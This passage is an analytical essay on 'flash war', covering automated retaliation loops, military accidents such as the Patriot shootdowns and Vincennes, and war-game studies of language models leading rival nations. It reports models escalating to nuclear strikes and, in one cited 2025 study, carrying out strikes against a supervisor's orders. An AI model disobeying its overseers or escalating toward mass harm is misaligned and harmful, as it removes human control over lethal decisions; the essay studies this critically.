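The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that if a flash crash could happen in a tightly regulated market, where algorithms should be easier to predict, a flash war could happen too. Although war has weaker rules than a stock exchange, most weapons are also less tightly coupled than trading algorithms. An electronic exchange connects thousands of traders all day and shows them the same prices almost instantly, while rival weapons meet only in certain places and commanders can keep them apart.

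### Damage potential

As Scharre uses the term, damage potential depends on the hazard of the task and the delay before a person steps in. For weapons, it also depends on how fast they can attack, how much ammunition they carry and how large an area they can reach. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

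A rough formula for his idea is:

damage potential = harm per attack × number of attacks before correction

The number of mistaken attacks an automated weapon makes is its rate of fire multiplied by the time it takes someone to stop it, up to the limit of its ammunition. Suppose a drone carries eight missiles, fires one a minute and begins to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. An operator who stops it after three minutes limits it to three mistaken attacks. If the enemy is jamming the radio link, the operator cannot stop it, and it fires all eight missiles.

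Scharre also asks militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of the same type could do, because they share the same software and so the same flaws. Fifty of these drones could make 400 wrong attacks. Human crews can misjudge targets too, but fifty crews are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Testing lowers the chance of failure but doesn't eliminate it. Scharre cites error rates of 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code after rigorous testing, which would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors in the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines. Most would be harmless, but nobody can test every combination of circumstances in which one might cause a failure.

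Damage potential describes only what one side's weapon does when it goes wrong, but the argument about flash wars depends on how the other side responds.

### Two cyber defenses that strike back

The most detailed of the early scenarios is in Velez-Green's essay for Defense One. It involves "active cyber defenses", programs that trace an attack to its source and mount a counterattack, also known as hacking back. In 2015 this was neither existing nor expected American policy, and he considered it technically feasible but extremely challenging. The scenario runs as follows:

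1. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information.
2. B's defenses trace the intrusion and attack A's computers, without human involvement.
3. A's defenses respond in kind. (The essay names B here, evidently by mistake.)
4. The volume of attacks grows until it crosses an automatic "redline", and one of the systems begins to retaliate against networks it had previously left alone. The conflict can also spread without redlines, as attacks disable some networks and others come online to retaliate.
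5. By the time people understand what is happening, an act of espionage has become a large conflict between two states.

The trigger is realistic, since states spy on one another's networks all the time. The second step is the weakest, because intruders often work through other people's computers and an automated defense may trace the attack to the wrong country. That country might do nothing, which would stop the escalation, or it might have automatic defenses and join in.

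The loop also needs two sides with similar systems. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), physicist Jürgen Altmann and political scientist Frank Sauer make this point about autonomous weapons in general, arguing that this kind of escalation would not occur against an adversary that lacked them.

Velez-Green argues that people who notice the exchange would be caught in a *prisoner's dilemma* over whether to switch their systems off. Each side would do better by continuing, whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both stopped. A country that stopped hacking back first would leave itself open to a rival that continued.

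His description also fits a milder problem, which game theorists call an *assurance game*. Perhaps each country would gladly stop if it knew the other was stopping, and continues only because it fears stopping alone. In that case, a believable promise to stop is enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a country that believed the promise would take advantage of it, so a truce needs enforcement or the threat of later punishment.

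Two governments that stumbled into a conflict over stolen files would probably be in a milder situation, since neither wanted it. But they would find it hard to send each other believable promises while attacking the networks they need to communicate.

### An illustration with numbers

The following figures are an illustration and do not describe any real system. Suppose that each side answers an attack with 1.1 times the force it received, and that one full exchange, with a reply from each side, takes 10 seconds. Each exchange multiplies the force by 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. Thirty exchanges fit into five minutes:

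1.21³⁰ = 1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304

The final reply is therefore about 300 times as strong as the first attack. If each side answers with 0.9 times the force received, the same formula gives 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.002, and the exchange dies away. The table shows the strength of the latest reply at different times, counting the first attack as 1:

| Time before people stop the exchange | Each side answers with 1.1 times | Each side answers with 0.9 times |
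|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| 3 minutes | 31 | 0.02 |
| 5 minutes | 304 | 0.002 |
| 10 minutes | about 93,000 | almost zero |

Doubling the delay at most doubled the damage from the faulty drone, but in the loop, going from five minutes to ten makes the latest reply about 300 times stronger. Intervening early therefore matters far more in the loop. If a team needs three minutes to work out what is going on, the force will already have grown about 30-fold.

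Even when the exchange dies away, the replies add up to about nine times the size of the first attack, compared with roughly 3,300 times when it grows.

One restrained side can be enough to shrink a conflict, provided that it judges the incoming force correctly. If one side answers with 1.1 times the force it receives and the other with 0.9, each exchange multiplies the force by 0.99, and the conflict slowly shrinks. But suppose both sides intend to answer with only 0.95 times what they received, and both overestimate every attack by 10 percent. Their real factor is 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, and after five minutes the force has grown 14-fold, even though each government could honestly call its own rules restrained. The secrecy and deception that Scharre describes would do the most damage here, because they make such misjudgments more likely.

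### Flight times, ammunition and preset limits

Computers can respond to each other more often than every 10 seconds, but most weapons take longer than that to reach their targets. A missile that flies at 1,000 kilometers an hour takes 12 minutes to cover 200 kilometers. If two ships at that distance respond only to missiles that have arrived, an hour is long enough for the first attack and four replies. The last reply would be less than one and a half times as strong as the first attack, and both captains would have had time to ask for orders.

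A system that responds to a launch instead of an impact avoids the delay and can fire back within seconds, however far away the enemy is. Altmann and Sauer note that during the Cold War, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, which gave officers time to recognize false alarms. Nuclear weapons do not fit the illustration well, because the first reply would already be a catastrophe and further escalation would hardly matter.

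Ammunition is another limit on escalation. Suppose each side in the illustration has 100 times as much ammunition as the first attack used. The defender runs out during its sixteenth reply, a little over two and a half minutes after the start, and the attacker has almost none left. By then the replies have grown about 17-fold instead of 300-fold. The battle could still be terrible, but it ends without anyone intervening unless fresh forces arrive, and moving them usually takes human decisions and considerable time.

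Preset limits can stop an exchange from escalating without ending it. If both systems are programmed never to exceed 10 times the size of the first attack, the exchange reaches that level after about two minutes and stays there. Ending the fighting requires another rule, such as a maximum number of replies.

The redlines in Velez-Green's scenario have the opposite effect, because crossing one broadens the response. Suppose two systems answer an attack with 0.9 times its force when it affects fewer than ten networks, and with 1.2 times its force when it affects ten or more. An attack on eight networks fades away, while an attack on twelve keeps growing. The operators would learn very little about what a slightly larger incident would do from years of small ones that ended well.

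Some automatic weapons cannot feed this kind of loop. At least 30 countries have missile defenses, such as the American Phalanx gun and Aegis system, that can fire without waiting for approval. A defense that only shoots down incoming missiles sends nothing back at the attacker, so its factor in the illustration is zero. But Altmann and Sauer point out that some advanced systems automatically target the source of incoming fire, which counts as a reply.

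### Why cyber conflict fits best

Most of these limits don't apply to cyberattacks. An attack can cross the world in a fraction of a second, and a program can repeat it without running out of ammunition. Scharre expects automation to advance faster in cyberspace than on the ground, where even potholes are hard for a machine to recognize.

He also describes a competition that showed some of the necessary technology, the Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Without human help, computers searched software for weaknesses, repaired those in their own networks and exploited those in their rivals'. The winner, Mayhem, could both detect a weakness and attack through it, the two abilities a retaliation loop needs.

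The same competition suggests a limit on escalation. An attack works only as long as the weakness it exploits stays open, so two automated defenses that repair weaknesses quickly might run out of ways to attack each other. Whether they escalate or stop attacking depends on whether they find new weaknesses faster than they close old ones, which the competition was not designed to measure.

An exchange of cyberattacks is also not a war in the usual sense, and Velez-Green does not explain how it would become one. Scharre argues that a large enough attack could do serious physical harm because people now depend on the internet for food deliveries and fuel pumps. A government might then respond with conventional weapons, but people would probably make that decision.

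Altmann and Sauer disagree with Scharre about physical weapons. They imagine a political crisis in which two swarms of armed drones operate close to each other. Each side's software has a split second to determine whether the other is attacking, and may fire first because waiting could mean losing its drones. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could trigger an attack.

Altmann and Sauer are probably right that fighting at very short range could escalate faster than people can stop it. Two drones 100 meters apart, each flying at 30 meters a second, can meet in less than two seconds. But such a clash can destroy little more than the machines already there. It can grow into a war only if more distant forces join in, and their longer flight times may give people time to intervene. "Flash skirmish" would therefore be a better name for what Altmann and Sauer describe, unless commanders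 have also automated the response of those distant forces.

Slow weapons can also escalate a conflict if nobody knows what they are doing. Scharre gives the example of the Sea Hunter, an experimental American ship that can operate without a crew. If an enemy jams its radio link and tries to board it, the ship can only follow rules that someone wrote beforehand. China once seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and returned it after protests. Scharre imagines a Chinese robot trying to seize an American one that has instructions to shoot. Even if the encounter lasted several minutes, a person could intervene only if the radio link was working.

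### "Hyperwar" and the "battlefield singularity"

A retaliation loop can happen only if governments first allow machines to attack without human approval. The usual explanation for why they might is competition over speed, which Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Scharre discuss in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans about "hyperwar". Both terms mean combat so fast that people can no longer keep up and have to hand control to machines.

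This outcome can arise without anyone wanting it, because if one side's machines react in a second and the other side waits a minute for human approval, the slower side may lose before it can respond. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would react if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". According to Altmann and Sauer, he said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a less scrupulous rival might force the United States to reconsider.

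Horowitz and Scharre add that the machines could all work properly and still make a conflict harder to control. A commander can tell a human crew to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, and the crew will interpret that order as events unfold. An autonomous system follows the rules it has, so its commanders commit to its responses before the crisis begins. A war could also become difficult to end if machines keep fighting faster than leaders can negotiate.

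In 2021 they wrote that even the most advanced AI had no ability to understand such broad guidance. That is out of date, because current language models can interpret an order like this and explain its purpose. It is still unclear whether a model would apply the order reliably when an enemy is trying to deceive it, and the rival government would have no way to check.

Horowitz and Scharre call fears of an "AI arms race" overblown. They do not think one is already under way, and they compare military adoption of AI to the earlier adoption of computers. They are partly concerned that belief in a coming hyperwar could be self-fulfilling, if governments automated their forces because they expected everyone else to.

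Some people in the military also resist automation. The X-47B, an experimental American drone that could land on an aircraft carrier by itself, was supposed to lead to a stealth combat aircraft. According to Scharre, naval pilots did not want one, so the Navy turned to a drone that refuels other aircraft, a job no pilot was eager to do. Such institutional self-interest may slow automation more than any concern about flash wars. It offers less protection in cyberspace, where there are no pilots to object.

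### When leaders have too little time

Some writers use "flash war" for a danger that requires no autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American military officers, begin an article with a fictional conflict in which American and Chinese leaders authorize a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific. In the story, even those leaders are not sure what caused the war, but historians are confident that neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons.

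In this second mechanism, fast warfare puts pressure on people. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that as AI speeds up conventional combat, leaders begin to fear that they could lose within hours, or that an attack could kill them or cut them off from their forces. They may then adopt riskier nuclear policies in advance, such as *launch on warning*, which means firing before the enemy's warheads have landed, or *pre-delegation*, which lets lower-ranking commanders launch without further orders. Time pressure also makes people rely more on intuition than careful thought, and more willing to let an algorithm judge for them.

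The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Requiring human approval would interrupt a chain of automatic retaliation, but it would do little for hurried leaders, who are already making the decisions themselves. They need more time, or less reason to fear the consequences of waiting. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law similarly says that human intervention made the 2010 crash worse because investors sold as prices fell.

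Automated conventional attacks could also lead to nuclear escalation. Some countries run nuclear and conventional forces through the same command systems. If such attacks damaged those systems, leaders might conclude that the enemy was trying to disarm them. Altmann and Sauer think that small drones might raise tensions even without attacking, because nuclear-armed rivals would be more nervous if swarms could plausibly destroy their antennas, sensors or missile launchers.

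### Whether militaries would give up control

Horowitz doubts that governments would behave as recklessly as many of these scenarios assume. Militaries want weapons that work, and they want control over them, especially nuclear weapons. Leaders dislike giving up the choice of whether to escalate a conflict. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control such weapons.

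He also thinks AI could give leaders more time to think, by recognizing a missile launch sooner or identifying a false alarm faster. And nuclear war plans already allow for sudden defeats in conventional war, so a faster defeat need not change them.

Horowitz's main prediction is that a government has more reason to risk using an unreliable system if it fears losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike. A government that is sure of its *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, can wait, because an enemy gains nothing by attacking first. It therefore has little reason to accept an unreliable system to gain a few minutes. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted than the United States.

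Horowitz claims that governments won't build systems that reduce their control, but he admits that Russia is a large exception. In 2018 President Putin described an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a large nuclear warhead, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's weak conventional forces, which make it depend more on nuclear weapons. An American general in charge of bombers said in 2016 that he preferred to keep a person aboard the new B-21.

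The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Horowitz himself says that military use of AI is too new to support even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability. He expects the most dangerous period to come early, when people trust a new system more than it deserves. As they gain experience, they may trust it too little for a while, and eventually about the right amount. That is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear-armed state first has to get through the early period without a disaster.

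AI might also weaken a government's confidence in its second strike by helping an enemy track the mobile missile launchers and submarines that make retaliation certain. Horowitz considers this difficult because a launcher can move after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives, and tracking submarines would take huge numbers of sensors with better batteries than exist today. But leaders act on what they believe about their own forces, and a government could lose confidence before its weapons were at risk.

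His argument works well against the danger of hurried leaders when both powers are secure, but less well in a crisis where only one is, because a single hurried government can start a nuclear war.

On automatic retaliation, his argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons but applies much less to cyber defenses. Most of the safeguards he describes are specific to nuclear weapons, and militaries may accept more risk elsewhere. In their 2021 paper, Horowitz and Scharre wrote that militaries arguably treat safety as secondary when they weigh accidents against falling behind a rival, and that accidents are routine even in training. The two positions are compatible if governments are cautious in proportion to the damage they can foresee. A program that hacks back against an intruder looks minor beside a nuclear missile, so officials might approve it with far less scrutiny. Even a government with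 full control over its own program would not control how the other side's system responds, and whether the exchange grows depends on both.

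## Evidence from military accidents, war games and simulated crises

In no well-documented military accident have the automated systems of two opposing sides triggered each other. In the accidents usually cited, sensors failed, software misidentified aircraft or crews misread their screens. War games and simulations come closer to this scenario. Language models playing rival leaders in simulations have often used nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell whether they provoked one another or would have escalated against any opponent.

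### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites' sensors had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

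This false alarm was a sensor error, not the result of automated systems interacting, because the United States had launched nothing and none of its machines was responding to Soviet ones. It shows how a nuclear exchange could begin if a government let a computer respond to such an alarm. Petrov could not launch missiles himself, but his report affected what Soviet leaders would hear in the few minutes they had. He later admitted that he had not been certain the alarm was false. His decision is good evidence that a person can catch a machine's mistake, but one case cannot show how often people will.

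An American false alarm in 1979 was just as one-sided. It led the United States to take its first steps toward retaliation. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, attributes the alarm partly to the coincidence of data from a training tape entering the warning computers just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station.

### Friendly fire from Patriot batteries

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 it hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and in early April it hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the battery with a missile. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in the system's 12 engagements of the war. Without the F-16 incident, the count is two in 11.

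The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot's software mistook their aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had to decide whether to fire, but they had only about a minute and no good reason to overrule the software. Testing had revealed the risk of misidentification before the war, but nobody had corrected it or included it in the operators' training. The Patriot crews were also fairly inexperienced and trusted the computer's output too much.

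The F/A-18 case did involve an interaction effect. When several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a "ghost track" of a nonexistent ballistic missile. No radar would have produced it alone. However, all the radars belonged to the same army, and there was no feedback loop in which each false track led to a larger one. The army could have looked for the problem by testing several batteries side by side.

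The F-16 incident looks most like an escalating exchange, because a radar's behavior prompted a real attack. But a pilot decided to attack, and the exchange ended after he fired one missile.

### How militaries buy software

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that such accidents result in large part from how militaries buy and develop software. Contractors have traditionally followed a "waterfall" process, in which they settle the requirements first and then design, build and test the system. Operators mostly get to try it near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. As a result, the controls may be confusing, and the military fields the system with some weaknesses it hasn't discovered and others it already knows about.

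His clearest example is another Patriot failure. During the Gulf War in 1991, a battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made the system less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on for so long. Anyone who had operated a battery in wartime could probably have told them that crews did.

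Ding also examines the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the plane climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued years earlier for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators had to compare altitude readings themselves in the middle of a battle.

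Interaction between automated systems may have played a part here too. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's track number with one entered by another American ship, then gave the old number to a Navy plane landing on an aircraft carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen data for a descending aircraft. If this is correct, the automated tracking systems of two friendly ships misled the crew, although the airliner was not reacting to either ship. Another explanation is that the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the airliner for a falling altitude.

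Ding accepts that Perrow's theory of normal accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems fits the F/A-18 shootdown fairly well. The theory fits the Tornado and Dhahran cases badly, because people had already identified the faults. Perrow's narrower definition would also exclude them, as it does Fukushima. Ding's account therefore explains most of these accidents better, although the two are compatible, because poor development can be why a military ends up with an overly complex system.

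His evidence for the remedy is weaker. It comes from the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when the US Air Force planned flights with software that its own developers had built in short cycles, using constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the program, the developers fixed it within 12 hours. This is one successful mission with scheduling software, and Ding acknowledges that a mistake by the software would have had different consequences from a mistake by a weapon. Another limitation is that all four of his main cases are American.

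User feedback would help least against a flash war, because operators can report a confusing screen but have no experience of how their software will behave against a rival's secret system. A military that updates its software quickly could learn from the first bad encounter if that encounter was small. But even a twelve-hour repair, which is fast for software, would be far too slow for an exchange that grows within minutes.

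### RAND's war game

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe a war game about a conventional conflict between forces that included AI and autonomous systems. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines and used these settings to signal resolve and commitment. The researchers report that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

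This war game is closer to the flash-war argument than any of the accidents, because it had opposing sides and the trouble came from speed rather than a faulty part. The players' use of the settings also shows how a commander who switches a weapon to a more automatic mode to look determined leaves less time to change course. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. That judgment predates current language models, which can read a diplomatic message well but may still misjudge whether the sender means it.

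A single game cannot show how likely such escalation is. Other players might have chosen more cautious settings, and isolating the effect of speed would require repeated games with slower machines. People also normally decide what the imaginary weapons in a war game do, so the result depends partly on what they already believe about autonomous systems. Wong and colleagues call their report exploratory and recommend more games.

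### Language models as rival nations

Language models made it easy to repeat a simulated crisis many times. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran 150 simulations with five models of that period. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each led a fictional nation for 14 days. Every day the nations chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and then learned what the others had done. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

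The researchers scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. In the scenario without an incident, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. None of the models showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks, and all of them tended to build up their militaries. Nuclear strikes were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions in any scenario.

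The exception was GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear strikes, and the output explaining one strike included "We have it! Let's use it." It ran under nearly the same rules as the others, so the difference must come mainly from the model. It also received less information about its rivals' past behavior, because the full record was too long for it to process.

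The first day's scores also suggest that the models were not merely reacting to one another. The nations chose that day's actions before seeing anyone else's, yet the average score was already above zero. In the scenario without an incident, they had nothing to retaliate against, although the researchers had given some of them conflicting goals. Some later moves may have been reactions. In one run, GPT-3.5 cited a neighbor's new nuclear weapons as its reason for launching a full nuclear attack, though a model's stated reason is only weak evidence of why it acted.

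Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept, and the five models they tested are now obsolete. Later studies found that newer models could still be dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study of 12 models in which some carried out nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem. Such disobedience reflects the model's own disposition, regardless of what the enemy does.

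Studies comparing language models with people have had mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared 107 national security experts with players simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models in that study were significantly more aggressive than the experts and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) found that six models chose much as humans did in the first rounds of four crises but diverged from them later. The models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation.

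### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, ran games without human players in which AI models led two fictional nuclear powers resembling the Cold War superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

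On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and announced an intention. Then they secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options formed a ladder from complete surrender (−95) to strategic nuclear war (1,000), but the models saw only the descriptions. Any choice in the nuclear part of the ladder had a 5 to 15 percent chance of being moved up one to three rungs by accident. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate choice.

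In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher levels are threats against cities, so not every such move was an attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident turned a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing, even when it was losing.

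Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. The median of its highest moves rose from 175 (deploying tactical nuclear weapons closer to the front) to 900 (among the final threats before all-out war). Payne suggests that its training created a reluctance to escalate that time pressure could overcome. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

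The rules may also explain the high levels of escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the higher rung gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so a side that made a concession while its opponent pressed on would lose ground. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but the rules for victory did not count the people killed. Payne's instructions added to the pressure to escalate by telling the players in one scenario that success "requires decisive nuclear action". A model that follows such instructions may be playing the game competently, and its choices are weak evidence of how it would advise a real government.

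### The same models without a live opponent

A larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, produced much lower figures. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of several courses of action in 151 situations written by experts. They collected about 380,000 answers by varying details such as the country the model was advising. In the 76 situations that concerned a crisis in which a country might escalate, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, although the models recommended nuclear threats 8 to 22 percent of the time.

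It is tempting to conclude that a live opponent turns a cautious model into a reckless one. But part of the gap between 2 percent and 95 percent comes from counting answers in one study and whole games in the other. Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average, with two players, so a typical game had about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

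1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

That is nearly half of all games. A 9 percent chance per decision would be enough to reach 95 percent. The two studies also used different rules, and only GPT-5.2 was tested in both. Jensen and colleagues offered just five responses to a crisis and awarded no territory for escalating.

They did show how much a model's answer can vary when no opponent is reacting to it. Averaged across the models, 31 percent of answers recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with about 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the figure by 8 percentage points for the Chinese model DeepSeek, but by little or nothing for several others.

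The models often gave different answers to the same question. The researchers asked each model every question five times, and in the crisis situations all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A researcher who changes a model's opponent and then runs a single game therefore cannot tell whether a different result came from the new opponent or from chance.

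### Separating disposition from interaction

The best way to separate the two explanations is to test the same model against a fixed opponent, whose moves the researcher decides in advance. Suppose that a model chooses its moves on an invented scale from 0, for peace, to 100, for all-out war, and that on average:

next move = a + b × opponent's last move

Here *a* is the model's disposition, meaning what it does when the opponent does nothing hostile, and *b* is how strongly it reacts. If the model averages 40 against an opponent fixed at 0, and 90 against one fixed at 100, then *a* is 40 and *b* is 0.5. Two copies of this model playing each other would settle at 80, because 40 + 0.5 × 80 = 80. Disposition accounts for 40 of those points, and the other 40 come from the copies reacting to each other.

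A second model might always choose 80, whatever its opponent does. Two copies of it would also end up at 80, but with no interaction effect. The simulations by Rivera and colleagues cannot distinguish these two cases, because every nation ran on the same model. Distinguishing them requires testing each model against a fixed opponent. Two copies of a model with *b* greater than 1 would keep climbing until they reached the top of the scale, for the same reason that the booksellers' prices kept rising.

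Payne did not run this test, but three of his games come close, because they share a scenario in which allies are watching for signs of weakness:

| Players | Highest level reached by either side | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (threat to destroy major cities) | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (nuclear attack on a military base in the homeland) | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 (announcement that nuclear use is under consideration) | 40 |

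The last of these is also the only one of the 21 games in which neither side reached the level of a nuclear strike. Payne concludes that the identity of the players mattered more than the balance of forces, which suggests that the models' dispositions explain the results. GPT-5.2 may also have reacted to its opponent, since its highest move was apparently 250 (a nuclear test) against Claude and 125 against itself. But those levels are just two steps apart, so a single accident could account for the difference.

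Payne also reports that opponents de-escalated only 25 percent of the time after a nuclear threat or attack, which he takes as evidence that threats provoke counter-escalation. But an opponent that ignored the threat could also de-escalate that rarely, so the figure means little unless we know how often opponents de-escalated after a conventional move.

The accidents in his games would allow a better test. Because they happened at random, a researcher could take cases in which a player chose the same action in similar circumstances, and compare the opponent's next move with and without an accident that made the action more escalatory. A consistent difference would show that one side's escalation caused the other's. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, but 21 games may be too few for a clear answer.

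*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), by Touchent, comes closest to using a fixed opponent. The first nine rounds of a conflict between two fictional countries are scripted, and the model decides only the tenth. Every model faces the same history, so differences between their answers cannot come from how the opponent played. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English, which is another result about the model and its instructions. To measure reactions to the opponent, the experiment would need a version in which the opponent shows restraint during the first nine rounds. It would also need an opponent that can retaliate, because in the existing game only the model's side has nuclear weapons and using them guarantees victory.

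Models can adjust to an opponent in simpler games. In an earlier study of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which Payne summarizes, Gemini exploited cooperative players and retaliated against those who betrayed it. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous. Two copies of a cooperative model would probably avoid an escalation spiral, but a country cannot choose which model its rival uses.

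### Ukraine and Iran

No publicly documented case from the fighting in Ukraine or Iran in 2026 shows opposing automated systems escalating against each other without human decisions. Both wars have involved many drones and missiles, and air defenses that must respond within seconds. But purely defensive fire cannot contribute to a cycle of retaliation, and a drone that steers itself toward a target is not necessarily responding to another machine.

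The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such escalation is unlikely. Once two countries are attacking each other heavily, a brief exchange between machines would be hard to notice, and neither side would want to publish how its weapons behaved. Investigators would need precise records from both sides to establish which machine acted first and whether a person approved each response. After the 2010 crash, researchers working with the market regulator could study every trader's records, but no comparable authority can demand the records of two armies at war.

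## Ways to stop a runaway exchange in markets and in war

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts activity once it crosses a set limit. US stock markets had one before the 2010 flash crash, and regulators have since added stricter ones. No comparable rule binds both sides in a war. Military proposals would instead slow an exchange, shrink it or keep it from starting, and several work only if the rival cooperates.

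### How market circuit breakers work

Regulators introduced a market-wide circuit breaker after the crash of October 1987. In 2010 its lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall in the Dow from the previous day's close. The Dow was down just over 9 percent at its lowest on May 6, so trading continued. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because the threshold rose to 20 percent after 2:30 p.m.

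The SEC approved changes to these market-wide halts in 2012, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. The thresholds now depend on the S&P 500:

| Fall from the previous day's close | Result |
|---|---|
| 7 percent | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13 percent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20 percent | Trading ends for the day |

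The S&P 500 was down about 8.6 percent at its lowest point on May 6, so the new rule's 7 percent threshold would have halted the market, but only near the end of the fall. The rule suits slower declines better. The index reached the threshold on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

Single shares have their own safeguard. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial in which a share that moved 10 percent within five minutes stopped trading for five minutes. But one mistaken trade could set off the pause, which came only after that trade had gone through. Under the replacement rule, "limit up-limit down", exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and reject trades too far above or below it. For most large companies the limit is 5 percent, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market stays at the edge of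 this band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes, and the exchange then restarts it with a single-price auction.

This rule would have prevented the 2010 trades in which $40 Accenture shares sold for one cent. Because the band moves with the average, a share can still lose much of its value, but more slowly. The band limits how far one round of selling in the feedback loop can push the price, and the pause gives people time to act before the next round.

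A circuit breaker with a known threshold can also speed up a fall, because investors who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it happens. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its share market after a 5 percent fall and closed it for the day after 7 percent. Prices reached both limits on the first day of trading. Three days later they reached both within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the rule.

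### The halts of August 24, 2015

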